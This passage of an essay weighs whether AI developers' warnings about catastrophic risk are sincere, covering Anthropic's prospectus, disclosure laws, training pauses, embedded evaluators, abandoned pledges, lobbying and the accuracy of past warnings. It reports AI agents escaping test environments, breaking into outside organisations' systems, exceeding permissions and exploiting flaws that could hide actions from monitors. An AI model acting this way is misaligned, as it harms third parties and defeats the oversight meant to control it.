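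The most important difference between what Anthropic tells the public and what it tells investors concerns recursive self-improvement. In September Amodei told the public that it was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also reports that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't limit the pace of its development unless the whole industry does.

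Those statements can all be sincere, just as a cyclist can support a ban on doping and still expect to lose to riders who dope until the ban takes effect. But someone who read only the essay would be surprised by how much Anthropic's investors are relying on the process that frightens its chief executive, and a shareholder who read only the prospectus might be surprised to learn that the chief executive wanted a law to limit that process.

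Lawmakers get a third version. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. Readers can judge Anthropic's own system cards by this standard, and the company would have little ground to call it unfair, having proposed it.

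Investors seem to have taken the warnings calmly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target of $70 to $78, and they ended the first day 17% higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This doesn't mean the buyers thought extinction unlikely. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor gains nothing by paying less for a share to allow for an outcome in which no one is left to own it, so the price mostly reflects the risk of smaller disasters, such as lawsuits or a ban.

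Shareholders who believe the warning also have little power to act on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) explains that the seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes. Other shareholders can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus but has not published one. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) gives the filing date as 8 June, while SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* gives it as 22 May. Altman has since said the company won't list its shares before 2027. According to SmartAsset, OpenAI must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, so its full risk factors may stay private for some time.

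The only glimpse so far of what OpenAI tells investors came in March 2026, when CNBC saw a document the company had given to participants in a funding round. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* summarises CNBC's report, which covers OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, a possible shortage of chips, and lawsuits, some of them over suicides that ChatGPT allegedly triggered. The summary doesn't mention extinction, but it is a summary of a news report, and a journalist looking for business news could easily have skipped a paragraph about humanity's future. Until the document is public, readers can't tell whether OpenAI left the subject out.

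### Telling an innocent gap from a guilty one

Companies have respectable reasons for leaving things out besides legal exposure and the danger of misuse. Describing a model's defences in detail would help people defeat them. Staff rushing to release a model write its card last. And because nobody has agreed on what a card should contain, two careful companies can produce very different ones.

Each of these reasons predicts a different pattern, and readers can look for it.

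| Reason for the gap | What one would expect to see | What would suggest concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Officials or outside evaluators see the full version | Nobody outside the company sees it |
| Hazardous detail | The company publishes the finding and leaves out the recipe | It publishes reassuring findings on a subject and withholds alarming ones |
| Legal advice | Good and bad news are equally guarded | Good news is specific and bad news is vague |
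| Haste | The missing part appears within weeks | It appears only after a journalist or former employee reveals it |
| No agreed standard | Gaps differ between companies and have no connection with results | A test disappears after a model does badly on it |

An omission also looks more innocent if the company has openly marked it, since readers then know what to ask about.

By these standards, Google's late model card seems to reflect haste, or at least a convenient use of the label "experimental". OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is consistent with the lack of an agreed standard. OpenAI also announced its removal of persuasion and gave a reason, though a suspicious reader would want to know how its latest models had been scoring. Meta could have published its scores for Llama 4 without giving criminals much help, so the need to withhold hazardous detail explains only part of that omission.

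The facts of the Medicare case don't yet favour any explanation. OpenAI may have spent the time investigating, waiting for legal advice or hoping the matter would go away. It would help to know the dates of its internal messages and whether anyone outside the company was about to reveal the incident.

Legal advice is the explanation for an omission that is hardest to separate from concealment, because the advice may be to conceal. If a company leaves out an embarrassing result because its lawyer said to, it is both following legal advice and concealing the result.

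A gap should lower a reader's opinion less when honest companies often leave the same one. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a developer is being candid. If 60% of candid developers and 70% of evasive ones publish their cards late, a late card raises the chance that this developer is evasive from 50% to 54%. If 2% of candid developers and 20% of evasive ones drop a test after a bad result, learning that a developer did so raises that chance from 50% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but a dropped test is probably stronger evidence of evasiveness than a late card. Critics complain most about lateness, which anyone can see, but the more damning omissions are hard to detect without help from inside the company.

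### What the law now requires

Until recently, a developer that published no safety documents was at most breaking a promise, but several laws have changed that. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, while the EU relies more on confidential reports to officials.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
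| The public receives | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the tests for catastrophic risk | Much the same | A summary of training data, and shortened safety documents where these would help reduce risk |
| Officials receive | Incident reports, and summaries of the risk from models in use inside the company | Incident reports | The full framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
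| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Developers may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

Both states place the fullest duties on large developers, and California's threshold is annual revenue above $500 million. The European column combines the AI Act with a code of practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

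California's law addresses some kinds of omission better than others. A large developer must now publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. If it makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can still drop a category of risk but has to disclose the change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that raised more than $100 billion in a month would probably care more about the embarrassment than the fine.

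Developers can still legally publish results without methods, because the law requires only summaries. Weak plans are also legal, because a developer has to describe how it would respond if a model escaped its control, but no official has to judge whether the response would work. A framework could comply fully and still have most of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found.

California's rule on redactions may help readers most. A developer that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Developers must therefore disclose many omissions they could otherwise have left unmarked, and an investigator can later compare the stated reason with the missing text. The exemption for trade secrets is still broad, because almost any detail of how a company tests its models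 could be useful to a competitor.

None of these laws would clearly have brought the news to Australia sooner. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, stolen model weights that lead to them, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Access to a health insurance portal might not qualify if nobody was harmed. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the European rules direct reports to European officials. If an AI agent enters a foreign government's systems, that government has to rely on the developer's goodwill or its own laws to be told.

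It is too early to know whether compulsory disclosure will make AI developers safer. Saeri and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent. After Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. But emissions are measured in tonnes, so anyone can compare two companies. Safety frameworks have no such measure, so publishing them puts less pressure on the company with the weakest framework.

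### Whether omissions cost companies trust

No published experiment appears to have measured how readers' trust changes when a developer's safety documents leave out catastrophic risk. The transparency index counts disclosures, the AI Safety Index records the opinions of seven specialists, and Saeri and colleagues examined companies' documents without asking anyone how they reacted to them. Critics who say that such gaps destroy public trust are inferring that effect.

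Nearly three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but gaps in technical documents can't directly cause much of that distrust. Very few people read system cards, and experiments on omission neglect suggest that those who do will mostly fail to notice what's missing. Most Americans also know too little about the companies to tell them apart. The gaps might still contribute indirectly, through headlines about a missing card or a late report.

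For specialists there is at least suggestive evidence. Russell and his fellow reviewers read the documents closely and gave low grades, which they blamed in their written comments on missing thresholds and audits and on developers' abandoned commitments to pause. But they were grading safety practices, not the sincerity of warnings. Krueger judged the companies' plans harshly while thinking that their leaders were becoming anxious.

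An experiment on omissions would have to separate whether readers notice a gap from whether they resent it. One group would read a system card with a section on loss of control, a second would read the same card without that section, and a third would read the shorter card with a note pointing out what was missing. If only the third group lost trust, the damage would depend on journalists and watchdogs pointing out the omission. A fourth group could read the shorter card with a note from the developer explaining that it had withheld the section for security reasons. This would test whether developers lose less trust when they admit an omission than when someone else points it out.

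Reporters quoted alarming passages from Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors for weeks, but they had nothing to quote from OpenAI's draft, which was confidential. If readers hold disclosed risks against a company and overlook the risks that companies leave out, the most open company may look the most dangerous, and its competitors will learn to disclose less.

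## Whether the companies' conduct matches their warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons, and each has backed away from a safety promise. Actions can be better evidence of sincerity than words, but only when a company that privately dismissed the danger would have acted differently. Most of the companies' cautious actions in 2026 came soon after their own agents had broken into other people's computers, when even a company that dismissed the danger had reasons to look careful.

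### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. The company halted runs in its research clusters that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted them one at a time as it secured them. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

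OpenAI called the cost of its two-week training pause "great" but gave no figure. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training continued.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time is a more lasting expense, an instalment cost in CSET's terms, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. Automated detectors watch the models as they work and pass suspicious activity to more powerful systems for investigation. After the most serious alarms, staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and OpenAI expects them to stop the activity if they can't. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

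Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun rewriting its safety framework. It is hard to judge whether this counts for or against the company until readers can compare the old and new versions.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and resumed on 1 October. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately disclosed weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, one of which could have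 let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

Either pause would be stronger evidence of sincerity if nothing had gone wrong first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would pause for two weeks after a break-in. Someone who started at even odds should then be only 54% confident that a developer who paused is sincere. If 15% of sincere developers and 3% of insincere ones would pause for two weeks without any incident, that person should be 83% confident after such a pause. Whether an incident came first probably matters more than how long the pause lasts.

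The pauses also responded to a narrower danger than the one in the gravest warnings. An executive who thought extinction warnings were absurd could still want to stop the company's agents from breaking into other businesses, to avoid being sued. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

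OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Holding back a finished model may well cost more than a two-week pause, since competitors can sell theirs in the meantime. But an agent that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might shelve it too.

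Anthropic took similar steps that summer, after its Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps were also a response to an embarrassment, so they deserve about the same weight as OpenAI's pauses.

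### Letting outsiders in

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. By December, Anthropic had kept more of that promise than OpenAI.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content.

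Anthropic seems to have offered all this in stages. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement,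 and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors. The table draws on *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
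|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview, and can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is planned | The work covers less than METR had proposed in October |
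| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training | It sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's six staff have four months for their assessment, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Regular employees can usually talk to their colleagues, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

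Under the restrictions, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee has told the assessors, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. The right should also ensure that gaps in the reports are marked.

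Weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which republished a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees are afraid, the assessors will learn less from the interviews they get.

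Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had fallen short, but he was pleased that the programme existed at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. The law didn't require it, but the company was under a good deal of political pressure and made the announcement in the same week that California sued. An insincere company in that position would probably have wanted a programme with respected names and limited access, but a sincere one worried about leaks might have agreed to the same terms, so the programme is weak evidence either way.

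Anthropic's earlier dealings with METR are better evidence. METR says that in 2025, before the break-ins, Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees for a review of a pilot risk report. The company had less to gain from looking cooperative then, because hardly anyone outside the field was paying attention.

### Developing faster while asking to slow down

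After another investigation of Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR thought most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

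Amodei was therefore asking the industry to slow down while his own company was moving about twice as fast as before, largely through the process he had called too dangerous to leave unchecked. His supporters can reply that he asked everyone to slow down together and never promised to slow down alone. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Even if it had stopped all development for six weeks, at this rate it would still do in a year what used to take it almost 1.7 years.

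METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. A developer would want to hide such a roadmap whether it feared a race or only wanted to win one.

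It is also hard to say how much publishing the finding hurt Anthropic. It made Amodei look inconsistent, but it appeared two weeks before the company listed its shares, when investors may have been pleased to read that progress had doubled. McCandlish said the work began well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it doesn't count as fulfilling the pledge.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating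 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A threshold does little to restrain a company that can decide for itself whether it has reached it, but METR's access at least opens that decision to challenge.

### Promises that gave way

Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company made this promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, and removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

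A public pledge constrains a company only if breaking it hurts the company. Anthropic listed nine months after dropping its pledge, at a price above its target, so the decision did it no obvious lasting harm with investors. In its favour, the company changed the policy openly instead of keeping the words and ignoring them. But the pledge was most valuable for the moment when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment became easier to imagine. People who found the pledge credible because breaking it seemed likely to hurt Anthropic should now think it was weaker evidence than it looked, and give less weight to the next one.

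In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. In a later letter, the company described the promise as applying to AI safety in general.

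Competition is a poor excuse for missing this target. The promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so it became easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI's total had risen fivefold, the promised amount would have shrunk to 4% of it. The 20% that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring doesn't make up for the missed target, because it is a share of a different total and goes toward safeguarding current models rather than learning how to align much more capable ones.

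### Scoring the commitments, and the White House accord

These cases come from two companies and attracted attention because they went wrong. In a broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed scoring scheme based on eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

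The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. As with the AI Safety Index, a low score may reflect secrecy, so some of those 11 may have excellent security. A high score can mislead too. OpenAI's first place suggests that a company can publish a great deal and still fail to keep an expensive promise.

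On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The accord mainly adds commitments to some kind of outside scrutiny from companies that had promised nothing about embedded evaluators. It also gives critics a text to hold them to. But the companies still decide much of what an auditor sees, and according to Formosa Deportiva, nobody has settled who should pay for the auditors or how they should report.

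The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to avoid keeping Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, because the company could keep the weaker promise and talk about that instead. OpenAI said that its four assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention the pledge, and he thought it plausible that the programme satisfied the accord but fell short of the pledge.

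### Lobbying and campaign money

The specific requests companies make to lawmakers are a useful check on their general public statements. The record is patchy and differs between companies.

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act is weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (*Time*, 2023) cites official documents showing that in 2022 the company urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. The next year, Altman toured the world calling for regulation. But someone can fear superintelligence and still think GPT-3 needs no special rules, and Altman and his colleagues wrote something close to this in May 2023. The lobbying shows that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for the products it was selling, but not what it believed about later ones.

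OpenAI's response to California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with its warnings, because the bill dealt with catastrophic risk. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and be liable for some of the worst harms. OpenAI opposed it in 2024, as Google and Meta did, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

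The Obsolete Newsletter, whose author plainly favoured the bill, concluded that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, whatever it has said, and that few of the arguments against the bill survive scrutiny. Preferring one national law to fifty state laws is reasonable, but in 2024 Congress was nowhere near passing one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no binding rule over an imperfect one. That choice fits poorly with an urgent fear of extinction and better with a belief that the danger was still some years away.

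OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic have since funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees formed in August 2025, began with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports a single national framework for AI regulation and has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is unconnected with the London pollster Public First.

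Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is evidence about him and not about everyone at OpenAI. He also signed the company's November proposal to limit how intelligent AI may become. The donation and the proposal are compatible if he wants strict national rules and no state ones, but voters who saw only the attack on Bores would have had trouble guessing that. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.02% of what it later raised by selling shares. The donation probably hurt the company more by drawing hostility from an administration that already accused it of fear-mongering. Critics who suspect regulatory capture will reply that this motive would explain the donation as well as sincerity would.

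### If others would build it anyway

Companies have a general answer, the race defence, to the charge that nobody who feared a technology this much would build it. They argue that someone will soon build dangerous AI whether or not they do, that a developer at the frontier can influence how it happens, and that they are more careful than the developer that would take their place. Altman made an early version of this argument in a 2015 email to Musk, in which he hoped that someone other than Google would build such AI first.

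Starting an AI company to reduce the risk of catastrophe makes sense if the numbers are right. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe without the new company. The founder expects its safety research and influence on the law to lower that chance by 4 points, and the extra competition to raise it by 3. Building then reduces the risk to 19%, and the founder can sincerely warn the public about a one in five risk while hiring engineers. If the competition adds 5 points instead, the risk rises to 21% and the founder is making things worse. Nobody can measure either effect this precisely, and the founder stands to become very rich if people accept the favorable estimate.

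Building AI is weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its warnings, because a sincere company that accepted the race defence would build too. Selection also weakens the evidence. Every frontier developer builds AI by definition, and people frightened enough to stay out don't run one, so building can't distinguish the sincere developers from the rest.

Developers may also keep building AI despite the warnings because they are indifferent to the danger. The Obsolete Newsletter reports, from several sources, that Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone but has dismissed efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense". Someone with that view could fully believe the warnings and still build AI as fast as possible. Audiences would then have reason to distrust him, but his conduct would not be evidence that the danger is imaginary.

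The weakest part of the defence is the claim that others would build the technology anyway, because the companies making that claim did much to create the competition. Astral Codex Ten recounts that OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and that Amodei's group left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety. Each new company then became one of the competitors that the others cite. A former climate activist, commenting on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, argued that the safety community had created the race, since ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI from people who would otherwise have ignored it. *What just happened?* similarly argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies advance in the name of safety.

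Even if that history is right, it counts against the founders' judgement more than their honesty, because people can start a race while sincerely trying to prevent one. It also doesn't settle what they should do now. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers would still be training models, so the defence that others would build the technology anyway could be true today although it was false in 2015.

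The race defence can justify only what a company must do to keep up with its rivals. Telling Australia promptly about an intrusion into Medicare's systems would not have put OpenAI behind its rivals. Letting assessors talk freely to employees might carry some risk of leaks, but Anthropic's terms with METR suggest that a leading developer can give more access than OpenAI has given and stay competitive. The defence also can't explain why a company would make a promise it expected to abandon under competition, since the competition already existed when it made the promise.

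A company that builds AI only because others would should want a law that restrains all of them, so opposing such a law is much better evidence against its sincerity than building is. Companies can fairly object that a state law doesn't restrain developers in China, or that a particular bill is badly drafted. But if a company expects the others to refuse, it gives up nothing by offering to slow down if everyone else does. The federal speed limit that Amodei proposed in November would be a real test of Anthropic's sincerity if Congress took it up, because outsiders could compare his essays with the amendments that its lobbyists asked for.

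## Whether earlier warnings proved accurate

A record of accurate warnings makes a developer more credible, because credibility depends partly on how well informed a source is. The record is only indirect evidence of sincerity, since a developer can sincerely raise a false alarm. But if a company made a long run of errors that all overstated what its products could do, listeners would have reason to suspect a bias, though they couldn't tell from the errors alone whether the company was deceiving them or deceiving itself.

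Warnings are harder to check for accuracy than ordinary forecasts because most are about what *could* happen, and an effective warning may prevent the harm it describes. It helps to separate a developer's claims about what its model could do from its claims about what might happen as a result.

### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake social media posts and automate spam.

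The announcement was milder than its later reputation suggests. It mentioned no threat to human survival, and OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both later of Anthropic, helped write it.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reports that academics who worked on language mostly said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate media hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, thought the academics were missing the point. He was sure that people would misuse the technology. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build an equivalent, so holding the model back would give society only a few months to prepare.

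In May OpenAI switched to releasing larger versions in stages, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original stance. By August the company knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI released the full model nine months after the first announcement.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. It also reported surveys by Cornell University researchers, in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version.

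OpenAI was right that the model could write convincing text, but the harm it feared had not visibly occurred. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. Delaying the release might also have prevented some misuse, but the five replications weaken that explanation, because a determined propagandist could have built a copy too.

Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times that "nothing happened", which is fair about GPT-2 but less fair to OpenAI's broader forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish", and in its final release the company expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. Current chatbots produce far more reliable and coherent text than GPT-2 did.

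Speakers can still lose credibility by warning early. If someone heard that OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and then saw OpenAI release it without incident, they had some reason to discount the next similar announcement.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the outside tests

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing* that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain similar abilities soon and warned that the fallout "could be severe". It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

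Several commentators thought Anthropic was overselling Claude Mythos. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, objected that a protection present in real software had been switched off for one demonstration. He also thought freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he accepted the demonstration as proof of concept. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, and called this solid incremental progress. *Against credulous AI hype* argued that readers should treat everything a company publishes with a new model as advertising.

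Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model and could check part of the claim. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute's task was to test the model's capability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The tests could therefore support the warning without showing why Anthropic issued it.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, based on industrial equipment.

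Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The AI Security Institute concluded in its first analysis that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that this analysis backed up Anthropic's claims. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

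Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on each skill. It combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, but they relied on results from an early version of Mythos or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

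Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and organisations that spend more on searching will find more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

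The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos found one vulnerability in it, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), concluded that the hype about the model "was primarily marketing". The result is good evidence that earlier tools had already searched curl thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about software that nobody had examined so carefully, and it hardly bears on the claim about exploitation.

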